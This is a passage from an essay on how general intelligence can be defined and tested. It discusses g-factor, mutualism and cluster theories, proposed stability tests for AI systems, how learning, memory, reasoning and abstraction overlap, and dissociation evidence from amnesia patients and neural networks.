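Here a₁ sets the speed of growth, K₁ is the limit that the ability would reach on its own, and M is the coupling, or how much one ability helps the other. The first term alone would give an S-shaped curve that levels off at K₁. The second term adds the help from the other ability. Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero, and the equation then simplifies to x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂. By the same reasoning, x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁. Solving the pair gives

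x₁ = (K₁ + MK₂)/(1 − M²)

x₂ = (K₂ + MK₁)/(1 − M²)

Suppose M is 0.3. Someone with a limit of 10 for both vocabulary and mental rotation would reach 14.3 on each. If their vocabulary limit were 12, they would reach 16.5 in vocabulary and 14.9 in mental rotation, even though their limit for rotation is still 10.

Now let the two limits vary independently across people, each with variance V. The covariance of x₁ and x₂ is 2MV/(1 − M²)², and each has a variance of (1 + M²)V/(1 − M²)². The correlation is therefore

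2M/(1 + M²) = 0.6/1.09 = 0.55

It isn't surprising that three models can reproduce one number, but adding more tests does not necessarily help distinguish them. In the sampling model, tests that use shares p and q of the elements correlate at √p × √q. This product has one number for each test, exactly as a single factor predicts. A factor analysis of Thomson's tests would therefore find a g, with loadings of 0.77 for vocabulary and 0.71 for mental rotation. Kovacs and Conway cite a 2009 proof by Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn that no statistical method can distinguish sampling models from models with g.

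Mutualism can also produce correlations that look as if g caused them. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities, independent limits and a coupling of 0.05 between every pair. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. Couplings this weak are enough because each ability gets help from fifteen others, whereas two abilities on their own would correlate at only 0.10. With four groups of four abilities, and couplings of 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them, the simulation produced four factors with a g above them, like Carroll's hierarchy.

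However, the model produces scores anything like human ones only if the strength of the couplings falls within a fairly narrow range. With sixteen equally coupled abilities, a coupling of 0.02 gives a correlation of only 0.07, and at one fifteenth (about 0.067) or above, the abilities grow without limit. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that small random disturbances from the environment stop the unlimited growth, but that would not explain why the couplings are strong enough in the first place.

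*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) notes that mutualism with equal couplings implies exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings. But the 2006 paper gives a case where the helpful relations run in a circle and no factor model is equivalent. Test scores could therefore rule out some versions of mutualism or some factor models, but they could not rule out one whole family in favour of the other.

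These explanations have very different implications for a component definition. If there is a common cause, every item on the list is an indicator of it, so leaving one out matters little. Under mutualism, the items support one another, and leaving out one that supports many others would be a serious mistake. Two people could also reach the same total, one through an exceptional memory and the other through language. On the sampling model, "memory" and "reasoning" are names for groups of tests, and the real components are elements that nobody has listed. If process overlap theory is right, executive processes should probably be prominent on the list.

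### What could tell them apart

The most direct test would be to change one ability and see whether another changes too. Suppose a training course permanently raises vocabulary by ten points. If g is the only link between the abilities and the course does not change g, mental rotation should stay the same. In the sampling example, half of the elements behind vocabulary also serve mental rotation, so rotation would rise by five points if the course improved all of vocabulary's elements equally. In the mutualism example, rotation would eventually rise by three points.

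In practice, a course might improve only the elements peculiar to the trained test, and then the sampling model also predicts no change in the other test. In their 2017 paper, van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that transfer is often weak and mostly limited to related abilities. This is evidence against couplings as strong as 0.3 between distant abilities, but it fits a network of many weak couplings. In the model with sixteen abilities, a lasting six-point gain in one would raise each of the others by only one point, which a training study could easily miss.

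Psychologists have also looked for mutualism by following people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* analyses data from 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies improved more in reasoning about abstract patterns, and those who reasoned better improved more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fit the changes better than a g model or a model based on investment theory, which holds that people use fluid reasoning to acquire knowledge. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, replicated the result in 227 children aged 6 to 8. They also ran simulations to check whether data of this kind could have favoured the rival models, and it almost always did when those models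 were true.

This is the best evidence for mutualism, since the other accounts do not predict that each ability should speed up the other's growth. But the studies did not experimentally change the children's vocabularies, so something they did not measure, such as how much the children read, could raise vocabulary first and reasoning later. The studies also cover only two abilities. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* adds a case in which growth in one mathematical skill improves another, but many more such links would be needed to explain the whole positive manifold.

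Evidence from early childhood is harder to interpret. Nancy Bayley found that test scores in the first three years of life were essentially uncorrelated with scores at 18. This fits mutualism, because in the model the final level of an ability does not depend on where it started or how fast it grew. But infant tests may measure something different from what later tests measure. Gilles Gignac argues that the g factor is already stable at age three, whereas under mutualism the correlations between abilities should grow over childhood. Van der Maas and Kan have replied that his main premise is wrong.

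The common-cause explanation would be much stronger if someone had found the cause. One promising candidate is the integrity of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, but according to Kovacs and Conway it explains only about 10 percent of the variance in g. They also describe research on very simple mental tasks that each correlate with g but not with one another, which suggests that g has several independent sources.

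They consider brain damage stronger evidence. It can impair spatial abilities and spare verbal ones, or the reverse, which should not happen if people use the same general ability for both. This seems right as an argument against a general ability, but it does not refute Jensen. If g is something like overall speed, an injury could destroy the machinery for spatial tasks and leave the speed of everything else unchanged. Jensen and Hans Eysenck cited specific impairments against the sampling model, because if each test draws on a random selection of elements, damage should affect many tests. They also objected that some seemingly unrelated tests correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these correlation findings are robust.

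Process overlap theory predicts more specifically that executive processes should explain why people differ in fluid reasoning. Two meta-analyses found correlations of 0.72 and 0.85 between working memory capacity and fluid reasoning. Kovacs and Conway also cite experiments by John Duncan and colleagues in which people watched two streams of letters and digits and read out the letters from one side. During each trial, a symbol showed which side to watch for the rest of the trial. Almost everyone with a fluid reasoning score below 85 (one standard deviation below the mean) ignored the symbol, and almost nobody above 100 did. Those who ignored it could still repeat the instructions afterwards, and they performed normally if the experimenters pointed out their errors after each trial. They had understood the task but did not keep the goal active, which looks very much like a bottleneck.

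A bottleneck could also explain why g accounts for more of the variance among people of lower ability, since a weak executive process would reduce all their scores. But van der Maas and colleagues say mutualism can explain this too.

Frischkorn and von Bastian tested the prediction more directly and found weaker support for it. They reanalysed data from 237 young adults who had taken four tests of fluid reasoning and twelve timed tasks that involve executive processes. In one task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They take longer than when there is no conflict, because they have to ignore the word. Frischkorn and von Bastian separated this kind of extra slowness from general slowness to see how well each predicted reasoning. General slowness correlated with reasoning at −0.17 to −0.36, while the slowness specific to executive processes correlated at only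 0.02 to −0.22.

This counts against the theory but doesn't refute it. Timed tasks may be poor measures of how well people keep a goal in mind, and the statistical model added the effects of the processes, whereas the theory multiplies them. Still, a theory that explains g by executive processes needs a measure of those processes that predicts reasoning better than plain speed does.

Van der Maas and colleagues suggest in their 2017 paper that several explanations are partly true. They combine mutualism, overlapping tests and a few especially influential abilities, such as working memory, in one network. This seems to me quite likely to be the right sort of answer, if only because it would be strange if abilities never helped each other or if tests never overlapped.

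The same paper reports that a network fitted scores on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale better than a standard model with g did. However, the network left out links that were not statistically significant, which gave it some advantage over a model whose structure came from theory.

### Clusters held together by mechanisms

Philosophers of biology use Richard Boyd's idea of a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that tend to occur together because causal mechanisms keep them together. The standard example is a biological species. Tigers share an anatomy, genes and habits because they have common ancestors, interbreed and have adapted to similar conditions. No single property is essential, so a tiger without stripes is still a tiger. Hybrids can also make the boundary of a species fuzzy.

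This is an attractive model for a component definition. If intelligence were such a cluster, the list of abilities would not need sharp boundaries, and a system could lack one of them and still count as intelligent. The list would not be arbitrary either, because researchers could point to the mechanisms that make the abilities occur together.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that general intelligence is a cluster of this kind. He starts from the ten-domain definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which he considers an improvement on single benchmarks but still a flat checklist. He says CHC theory describes which abilities go together but does not explain what keeps them together. He proposes that mechanisms such as memory consolidation and executive control maintain people's abilities under strain. When stress weakens someone's working memory, for instance, they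 can direct their attention more carefully or rely on what they already know. Reynolds concludes that evaluators should test whether an AI system's abilities persist, as well as whether it has them, and that they should not weight the ten domains equally.

One step in this argument needs more support. The positive manifold is a pattern of correlations across people, so it does not show whether any individual has Reynolds's mechanisms, which stabilise abilities within one person.

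Mutualism could connect the two levels, since it describes growth within a person and predicts correlations between people. But it supports only part of Reynolds's view. In the model, abilities return to their former levels after a temporary disturbance, which is a kind of homeostasis. If an injury permanently lowers the limit of one ability, however, the others decline too, whereas Reynolds expects them to compensate. The basic model has no mechanism for compensation.

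### Testing whether a profile lasts

Reynolds proposes three stability tests, which he has not yet tried on any system. The first measures how well a system keeps its profile of strengths and weaknesses. Evaluators score it in all ten domains, then test it again after delays of a day, three days and a week, with rephrased questions, and without some of its usual aids, such as a searchable database. They correlate each new set of ten scores with the original, average the correlations, and convert the average, r, to a scale from 0 to 1 using (1 + r)/2.

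A correlation depends only on the shape of the profile, so it would still be perfect if every score fell by half. Reynolds therefore asks evaluators to report the change in the average score as well. The scale is also more lenient than it looks. A system whose strengths and weaknesses were shuffled at random would score about 0.5. It would score below 0.3, which Reynolds calls highly brittle, only if its strengths tended to become weaknesses and its weaknesses strengths.

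More importantly, the test does not measure whether the abilities form a cluster. A pocket calculator has a stable profile because it will be as good at arithmetic and as bad at everything else next week as it is today, but its abilities do not form a cluster.

The calculator would fail the second test, which measures durable learning. Evaluators teach the system something new, check that it has learned it, and test it again after the same three delays in fresh sessions without notes or tools. If it scores 80 percent at first and then 60, 40 and 20 percent, it has retained 75, 50 and 25 percent of what it learned, for an average of 0.5. In the third test, the system gets up to five attempts at a hard problem, with minimal feedback. If its error rate falls steadily from 80 to 20 percent, it scores 0.75. It scores lower if the error rate rises between attempts.

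Reynolds combines the three results by multiplying them and taking the cube root, so a strength in one makes up for only part of a weakness in another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.55, where an ordinary average would give 0.67.

Testing a system without its aids raises the question of what counts as part of the system. Reynolds compares two imaginary systems that both answer 80 percent of retrieval questions correctly. When evaluators weaken the aids, one system falls to 45 percent and the other to 70. When they remove the aids, the scores fall to 20 and 65 percent. He says that the first system's aids substitute for an ability it lacks, while the second's extend an ability it has. This distinction is useful for a database but less clear for a model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, which Reynolds also proposes to shorten. Shortening it may be more like damaging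 a person's working memory than taking away their notebook.

### Would a machine have the same cluster?

Reynolds makes four predictions that could prove him wrong. One is that among systems that reason equally well at first, those that retain little of what evaluators teach them will be worse at new reasoning problems three days later than those that retain more. This might be true of people, but it seems likely to fail for many language models. If a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed after release, it does not retain new facts from one session to the next, but its reasoning does not get worse over three days either. Reynolds accepts that if reasoning holds up equally well in both kinds of system, his account of how learning supports reasoning is wrong.

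Even if human abilities form a cluster, the mechanisms that cause this may be specific to human brains and lives. Children learn to see, talk, remember and reason over the same years, with the same brain and usually in the same schools. But developers can build these abilities into a machine separately or leave some out. Text-only language models, for instance, have solved hard mathematical problems without being able to see or hear.

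AI systems have a positive manifold too. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected the benchmark scores of 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. On the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82. Among the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, a single dimension accounted for 90 percent of the variance, considerably more than g usually does in people.

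But these correlations may have little to do with how abilities work together inside a model. Later models were better than early ones at everything, which is enough to make scores correlate, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages. Krakauer points out that the models also learned from overlapping text, and that their developers worked to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. On four benchmarks, the leading dimension's share fell from 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent for those released from September 2024 on. The later group contains only four models, so the fall might be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if developers had begun to specialise.

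If the abilities of AI systems occur together because of developers' choices, they could stop occurring together whenever those choices change. Boyd's idea allows for such outside mechanisms, since natural selection also acts on tigers from outside. But Reynolds wants to evaluate a single system by what it can sustain on its own, so he treats outside influences as background.

He therefore has to decide how much the mechanisms matter. If only the human mechanisms count, a machine could have every ability on the list, keep them all for years and still not be generally intelligent, which would make the definition useless for judging AI. If any mechanism counts as long as the abilities last, evaluators only need to look at behaviour, which is all his tests measure. But then persistence, durable learning and self-correction are three more required capacities that evaluators could add to the checklist.

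## Can learning, memory, reasoning and abstraction be defined apart from one another?

Reynolds's test of durable learning, in which evaluators teach a system something and test it again up to a week later, would work just as well as a test of memory. This is a problem for a checklist, because evaluators can check learning and memory separately only if they know how the two differ. The same problem arises for memory and reasoning, and for reasoning and abstraction. Experiments can show whether people or machines have one of these functions without another, but experimenters first need to know what would count as such a case.

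### Learning and memory

Learning apparently requires at least a little memory, since nobody can observe learning without it. A pupil who repeats a new French word a minute after hearing it has retained it for that minute, and if she had not retained it at all, there would be no sign that she had learned it. Memory can exist without learning, though this is clearer in machines than in people. People once learned most of what they remember, but a pocket translator leaves the factory with a dictionary that it can store and retrieve but never learned.

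Published definitions of learning and memory overlap in much the same way. *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (Barron, Hebets and colleagues, 2015) collects several dozen definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and machine learning. One group of neuroscientists defines memory as a behavioural change caused by an experience, and learning as the process of acquiring memory. But a neuroscience textbook in the same collection defines learning as a change in behaviour as a result of experience, which is almost the same as the first group's definition of memory. Another definition includes storage and retrieval in learning, which leaves no separate role for memory.

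Learning can be defined without mentioning memory. In 2013, the psychologists Jan De Houwer, Dermot Barnes-Holmes and Agnes Moors defined it as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment. They count any observable response as behaviour, including salivation and brain activity. A regularity is anything more than a single stimulus at a single moment, such as a sound that keeps recurring or a light that comes on just before food arrives. If a person jumps at a loud bang but stops jumping after the twentieth bang, only the stopping counts as learning.

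This is called a functional definition because it treats behaviour as a function of the environment and leaves open what happens in between. Newborn babies close their hands when something touches their palms, but later they stop. They have learned something if they stop because of the repeated touching, but not if they stop because their brains mature on a genetic schedule. An experimenter could in principle find out which by varying the number of touches, without knowing anything about the brain.

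The process in between might even be reasoning. People become afraid of a light before they have felt any shock if they are told that an electric shock will follow it, but not if they are told that a shock will *not* follow it. Both sentences pair the words "light" and "shock", so the effect must depend on understanding the sentence. De Houwer and his colleagues count this as learning too. They define learning as an effect and treat reasoning as one way of producing it, so the two are distinct even when they occur together.

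De Houwer has since extended the definition from organisms to systems in general. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, he objected to the usual view of learning as a mechanism for storing information, because different systems probably store information by different mechanisms, which makes their learning hard to compare. His definition avoids this problem, which is a considerable advantage for anyone who wants to put people and AI systems on the same list.

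Barron and colleagues instead define learning as a structured updating of a system's properties, based on the processing of new information. They treat changes in behaviour as evidence of learning, not as learning itself. Suppose rats explore a maze that contains no food. Their behaviour doesn't change noticeably, but when experimenters later put food in the maze, these rats learn its location more easily than rats that hadn't explored it. According to Barron and colleagues, the rats were already learning while they explored. De Houwer can agree that the exploring caused the later change, but on his view nobody can claim that the rats learned anything until their behaviour changes. If the experimenters never added food, Barron and colleagues would still say that the rats had learned, and De Houwer would not.

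Barron and colleagues' rival definition of learning is closer to how most people use the word, but it is harder to apply because, as they admit, researchers can rarely measure learning directly. It is also very broad, since a phone that saves a photograph has arguably updated its properties by processing new information. And it doesn't separate learning from memory, because a property that reverted at once would hardly count as updated.

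The functional definition does better here, because it allows memory to come in as a second quantity. An evaluator can measure how much of a lesson a system has picked up just after the lesson, L, and what share of this it still has a week later, M. Its score after a week is then

L × M

Testing a system soon after a lesson and again later partly separates learning from memory. A system that learns 80 percent of the material and retains half of that scores 40 percent on the later test. So does a system that learns 40 percent and retains all of it, but the first system has a problem with memory and the second with learning. The separation is imperfect because even the earlier test requires a few minutes' retention, and no fact about learning determines whether to give that test after five minutes or ten.

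### Memory and reasoning

Burnell and colleagues define memory as the ability to store and retrieve information over time, and reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions and make inferences by applying logical principles. Two systems could multiply whole numbers from 1 to 12 in different ways. One looks up each answer in a table of 144 stored answers, and the other works it out by repeated addition. Both give the same answers to all 144 questions. Most people would say that the first system remembers and the second reasons, but the answers alone give no basis for that distinction.

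An evaluator can tell the systems apart only by learning about their mechanisms or by asking questions from outside the table. Inspecting how they work would settle the matter. Timing them might also help, since repeated addition takes longer as the numbers grow, while a lookup may not. The simplest test is to ask for 13 × 14, which the second system will answer with 182 and the first will be unable to answer.

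Questions from outside the expected table can still mislead an evaluator, because the designer may have built a bigger one. Any finite list of questions could be answered from a table, but in practice the table may be too large to build. A multiplication table for numbers up to 99 needs 9,801 entries, which a computer can easily store, but a table for all pairs of twenty-digit numbers would need nearly 10⁴⁰. A system that reliably multiplies randomly chosen twenty-digit numbers must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole answers.

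A system that works out an answer may still look up parts of it. For example, a person who works out 47 × 86 on paper recalls that 7 × 6 is 42, 4 × 6 is 24, 7 × 8 is 56 and 4 × 8 is 32, then shifts these products into their proper places and adds them to get 4,042. Since this kind of reasoning uses memory, the useful distinction is between answers that a system already has and answers that it has to construct, often from things it remembers.

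Hendrycks and colleagues define on-the-spot reasoning as the deliberate but flexible control of attention to solve novel problems that a system can't solve by relying exclusively on learned habits, schemas and scripts. The word "exclusively" allows long multiplication to count as reasoning even though it uses recalled products. But the definition also makes reasoning depend on a system's past. A child who has never seen 7 × 8 has to reason to work it out, but a year later the same child knows the answer from memory. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether a question tests memory or reasoning without knowing what the system has met before.

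The two multiplying systems also reveal a tension in the framework of Burnell and colleagues. Their taxonomy covers only what a system accomplishes, so the two systems are equal up to 12 × 12, and both should get credit for mathematical reasoning, which in their taxonomy includes basic arithmetic. But they also write that, typically, "automatic pattern matching would not be considered reasoning". Matching a question to an entry in a table is automatic pattern matching, so the first system should get no credit. These two positions contradict each other if "what a system accomplishes" means its answers to those 144 questions.

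They are compatible if the accomplishment is defined more broadly as solving problems of a certain kind, including unfamiliar ones. The remark about pattern matching is then a prediction that pattern matchers will fail on problems that are new to them. Evaluators can check this with private test questions, which Burnell and colleagues already recommend. The drawback of this reading is that a system that handled unfamiliar problems as widely as a good reasoner would be reasoning, however automatic its methods were. A chess master who sees the right move at a glance, in a position new to her, would also be reasoning. This drawback seems acceptable, because otherwise the taxonomy would depend on mechanisms.

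Mechanisms also matter at a few other points, where the same reading doesn't help. Burnell and colleagues define working memory as the ability to manipulate information *internally* for a goal, so a system that does its intermediate calculations on an external notepad hasn't shown working memory, even if it gets the same results. They also list generating internal thoughts as an ability, but concede that it may be impossible to evaluate.

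### Reasoning and abstraction

Researchers have used the words learning, reasoning and abstraction for going from particular cases to something general. In one of the machine learning definitions that Barron and colleagues collected, learning is forming general concepts by observing specific examples. Burnell and colleagues describe inductive reasoning as drawing general conclusions from specific facts or observations. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), a collection of training data and tests for AI models that generate video, treats abstraction as one of five basic capabilities and defines it as extracting generalizable patterns from particular instances. Its example tests for abstraction are sequence completion and Raven's matrices, which psychologists usually regard as a test of fluid reasoning.

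The overlap would remain even if the terms were defined more precisely, because any inference from some cases to others depends on choosing which features matter, and abstraction is choosing some features and ignoring the rest. For example, a whale is shaped like a shark but feeds its young like a cow. An analogy with the cow leads to the correct conclusion that whales are warm-blooded, while an analogy with the shark leads to the wrong one. Burnell and colleagues define analogical reasoning as identifying similarities and using them to draw conclusions, but any two things are similar in some respect, so most of the difficulty is in picking the right similarity.

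No amount of data can settle the choice, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before 2030. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds nobody examines before 2030 are green, and the second implies that they are blue.

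Whether "grue" or "green" looks artificial depends on the vocabulary one starts with. "Grue" looks artificial to us because its definition includes a date and the definition of "green" does not. Goodman answered this objection by adding a second word, "bleen", for blue things that someone examines before 2030 and green things that nobody examines before then. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", because it would mean grue things that someone examines before 2030 and bleen things that nobody examines before then.

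Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions. Other philosophers have thought that green things share a real property and grue things don't. On either account, the reason for preferring "green" does not come from the observed colours of emeralds. Someone who reasons from past emeralds to future ones must already have a suitable concept, or a disposition to form one.

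This affects ordinary test questions. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 8, most people would say 16, because each number is double the last. But 14 also fits, since the numbers might go up by 2, then 4, then 6. The question therefore measures both reasoning and a preference for the patterns that the test's author finds natural. Likewise, the 144 stored answers also fit a rule that matches ordinary multiplication when both numbers are 12 or less and gives 5 otherwise. When evaluators ask for 13 × 14, they are partly checking whether a system generalizes the way people do.

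Reasoning and abstraction are still different things. Deduction doesn't require new concepts. Someone who has no idea what "glorp" and "fleem" mean can still conclude from "all glorps are fleems" and "Max is a glorp" that Max is a fleem. And a program that labels photographs as cats ignores many differences between them without drawing any further conclusion. Grue shows only that induction and analogy require abstraction. This matters for component definitions because designers of tests for general intelligence tend to be especially interested in those two kinds of reasoning.

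### Where two frameworks put the four functions

Given how much the functions overlap, it isn't surprising that the two current lists of ten divide them differently.

| Function | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Continual learning belongs to long-term memory storage | A faculty of its own |
| Memory | Separate domains for working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval; factual knowledge is a further domain | One faculty, which includes factual knowledge; working memory is an executive function |
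| Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning, which includes planning and understanding other minds | A faculty of its own, which includes arithmetic; planning, understanding other minds and fluid reasoning are elsewhere |
| Abstraction | Abstract reasoning belongs to on-the-spot reasoning | Concept formation belongs to learning, and analogy to reasoning |

Some of these differences are mostly about how to classify an ability, not what it is. Burnell and colleagues put working memory among the executive functions because, despite its name, it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a separate domain, but they also describe it as maintaining and manipulating information in active attention.

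The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is harder to classify. People sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told the rule, and the examiner says only "right" or "wrong" after each card. Hendrycks and colleagues use the test to measure adaptation, which they count as part of on-the-spot reasoning. In the other taxonomy, working out the rule from feedback seems to fall under reinforcement learning, the ability to learn from the consequences of actions. So the same performance could be evidence of reasoning on one list and of learning on the other.

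The frameworks can even classify the same failure differently. Suppose an AI assistant reads a 300-page manual into its context window, answers questions about it correctly all day, and knows nothing about it the next morning. Burnell and colleagues accept that systems can learn "in-context", from text in their context window, so by their definitions the assistant learned the manual and then forgot it. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a large context window as working memory that compensates for missing long-term storage, which they describe as the capability to continually learn. On their account, the assistant held the manual in working memory but never learned it in this long-term sense.

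Both descriptions fit everything the assistant did, so more observations of its behaviour wouldn't help us choose between them. But what we want the assistant for might give us a reason to choose one. Someone who wants an assistant for single tasks can reasonably call what happened during the day learning, while someone who wants a colleague that improves over months has reason not to.

### Functions that overlap but fail differently

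Defenders of lists can accept nearly all of this. Hendrycks and colleagues call their ten abilities "deeply interdependent", and *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* makes a similar concession about its five, but adds that each is still distinct enough to help diagnose what a model can't do. Two functions can depend heavily on each other and still fail in different ways. For example, Burnell and colleagues distinguish failing to learn something from forgetting it later.

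This reply works for the other pairs too. If someone erases the entry for 7 × 8 from the first system's multiplication table, it will get that product wrong and every other one right. If someone damages the second system's adding procedure, it will make the same kind of mistake in many different products. The first is recognizably a failure of memory and the second a failure of reasoning, even though the two systems gave identical answers before the damage. Reasoning and abstraction can also fail separately. A system that sorts the world into grue and bleen things can reason flawlessly and still confidently expect blue emeralds in 2030, because it needs better concepts. A system that has the concept "green" but concludes from "all emeralds are green" that some emeralds are not needs better logic instead.

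So the four functions can be defined well enough to be told apart by their failures, at least when evaluators test more than once or outside familiar cases. But this doesn't settle what belongs on a list, because different failures are too easy to find. A system can forget 7 × 8 without forgetting 6 × 9, or the reverse, and nobody would propose a separate cognitive function for each. A defender of lists needs a further reason to group those two failures under "memory" while treating failure to learn as a failure of a different function.

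## Do experiments separate these functions in people?

Brain damage tends to impair many abilities at once and leave many others intact. It rarely removes a single fact, such as the product 7 × 8. Psychologists use these patterns to argue about which abilities belong together, so injuries might justify how a list groups abilities into functions. In healthy people, psychologists have looked for the same divisions by training or overloading one function to see what happens to another, and by extracting factors from test scores.

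### Learning a skill without remembering the lessons

The best-known patient in this research is a man called H.M. Surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he forgot events soon after they happened. His amnesia was unusually pure. *The Nature of Amnesia* reports that he did badly on memory tests but had an above-average IQ and normal language and perception. So H.M. could do the reasoning an IQ test requires even though he could not form lasting memories of facts and events.

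H.M. could still learn skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while looking at it in a mirror, with his arm hidden from direct view. According to *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, he improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of seeing the task before. In *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*, Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) found that patients with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease learned mirror tracing as well as healthy people did and applied the skill normally to a new pattern. H.M. still had the skill a year later.

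In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found something similar with reading, in an experiment described in *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome* (Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015). Cohen and Squire tested eight amnesic patients and six healthy people. Four of the patients had Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually in alcoholics. Three had lost memory after electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for depression, and one had another brain injury. All the participants read aloud cards that each showed three nouns in mirror writing. They read five blocks of ten cards on three consecutive days and one more block thirteen weeks later. Only half of the cards came up repeatedly.

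Someone can get faster on new cards only by getting better at reading mirror writing, but on repeated cards, remembering the words also helps. Everyone got faster on both kinds of card, but the patients gained less from the repetition than the healthy group did. The patients also had trouble recognizing the words they had read. Thirteen weeks later, they could still read mirror writing.

Oudman and colleagues are not quite consistent about how normal this learning was. They report in their summary table that the patients learned at a rate equivalent to the healthy group's, but they conclude from the mirror-reading studies as a whole that Korsakoff patients need extra sessions. With groups of eight and six, a moderate difference would be easy to miss.

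These patients had trouble both learning and remembering facts and events, but they could learn and remember skills. A person who can still read mirror writing after thirteen weeks has remembered something, and a person who cannot recognize a word after seeing it many times has arguably failed to learn it. Squire calls memory for facts and events declarative and the rest nondeclarative. Both kinds involve learning as well as remembering, whereas Burnell and colleagues list learning and memory as separate functions.

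Older memories give better evidence for separating learning from memory. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Squire (2020) describes a test he devised in the 1970s, in which people picked out the names of real television programmes from invented ones. Each real programme had run for a single season, so the public had seen about as much of the old ones as of the recent ones. After five sessions of electroconvulsive therapy, patients did much worse on programmes from the previous three years, but just as well as before on those from four to seventeen years back. In a later study, patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure inside the temporal lobe, did poorly on news events from after their amnesia began and from the five years before it, but their memory for earlier events was intact. People can therefore keep old memories after largely losing the ability to learn new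 facts.

How much memory people with amnesia keep depends on their brain damage. Two of Squire's patients, whose injuries extended well beyond the hippocampus, could not recall any event from their early lives. He concludes that there is no single "amnesic syndrome".

### What a dissociation rules out

A dissociation occurs when damage impairs or changes one function and spares another. H.M. showed a single dissociation, because he was bad at remembering events but good at mirror tracing. A single dissociation can arise simply because one task is harder than the other. Suppose that recognizing words takes 80 percent of a general mental resource and reading mirror writing takes 40 percent. A patient with 60 percent of the resource left would fail to recognize the words but could still learn to read mirror writing, even though both tasks use the same resource.

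In a double dissociation, another patient has the opposite pattern, which in this example means recognizing the words but failing at mirror reading. No amount of the single resource in the example could produce that pattern. More generally, if two tasks depend on a single resource, and having more of it never makes anyone worse at either, then a person who does better than someone else on one task cannot do worse on the other. So if two patients each do better than the other on a different task, damage must be able to affect at least two different things.

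Martone and colleagues found such a pair in 1984, according to Oudman and colleagues. They gave a mirror-reading task to eight people with Korsakoff's syndrome, ten with Huntington's disease, which damages the basal ganglia deep in the brain, and ten healthy people. The Korsakoff patients learned the skill at a normal rate but did not recognize the words, while the Huntington patients showed the reverse pattern, so difficulty alone cannot explain both results.

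Learning a skill may still depend on knowledge. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the tracing task and could use them while he worked, though he later forgot having done so. The experiments therefore show that a person can keep a skill without keeping a record of facts, but someone who could not understand or briefly retain the instruction "trace the star" might never have acquired the skill.

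### Double dissociations without separate parts

Neuropsychologists have often gone further and concluded from double dissociations that each task has its own module, a part of the mind or brain dedicated to it. David Plaut tested this inference on an artificial neural network in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). *Commentary on Thomas* explains that he trained the network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning, represented as a set of features. Concrete words such as "table" had more features than abstract words such as "truth". Some connections were feed-forward, carrying signals from spelling towards meaning. Others were recurrent, sending signals around in loops so that features already active could help to fill in the rest.

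Concrete words had more features, so the recurrent connections helped more with them and the network depended less on the feed-forward connections. When Plaut damaged the feed-forward connections, the network did relatively worse on abstract words, and when he damaged the recurrent connections, it did relatively worse on concrete words. This is a double dissociation, and the usual reasoning would assign each kind of word to its own module. But the network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word.

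Plaut's result is a weaker objection than his title suggests. His network had two sets of connections that did different jobs, so a neuropsychologist would have been right to infer that damage could affect two different things, but wrong to name those things after the tasks.

*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* challenges even the weaker inference. It presents a network with one route and one mechanism that still appears to show double dissociations, because random damage sometimes hurts one task more than the other. Suppose damage lowers two scores equally on average, but the difference between them follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. Of 1,000 damaged networks, about 23 would do at least 10 points better on the first task than the second, and about 23 would do the reverse. If researchers reported only those 46 cases, they would seem to have excellent evidence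 for two mechanisms.

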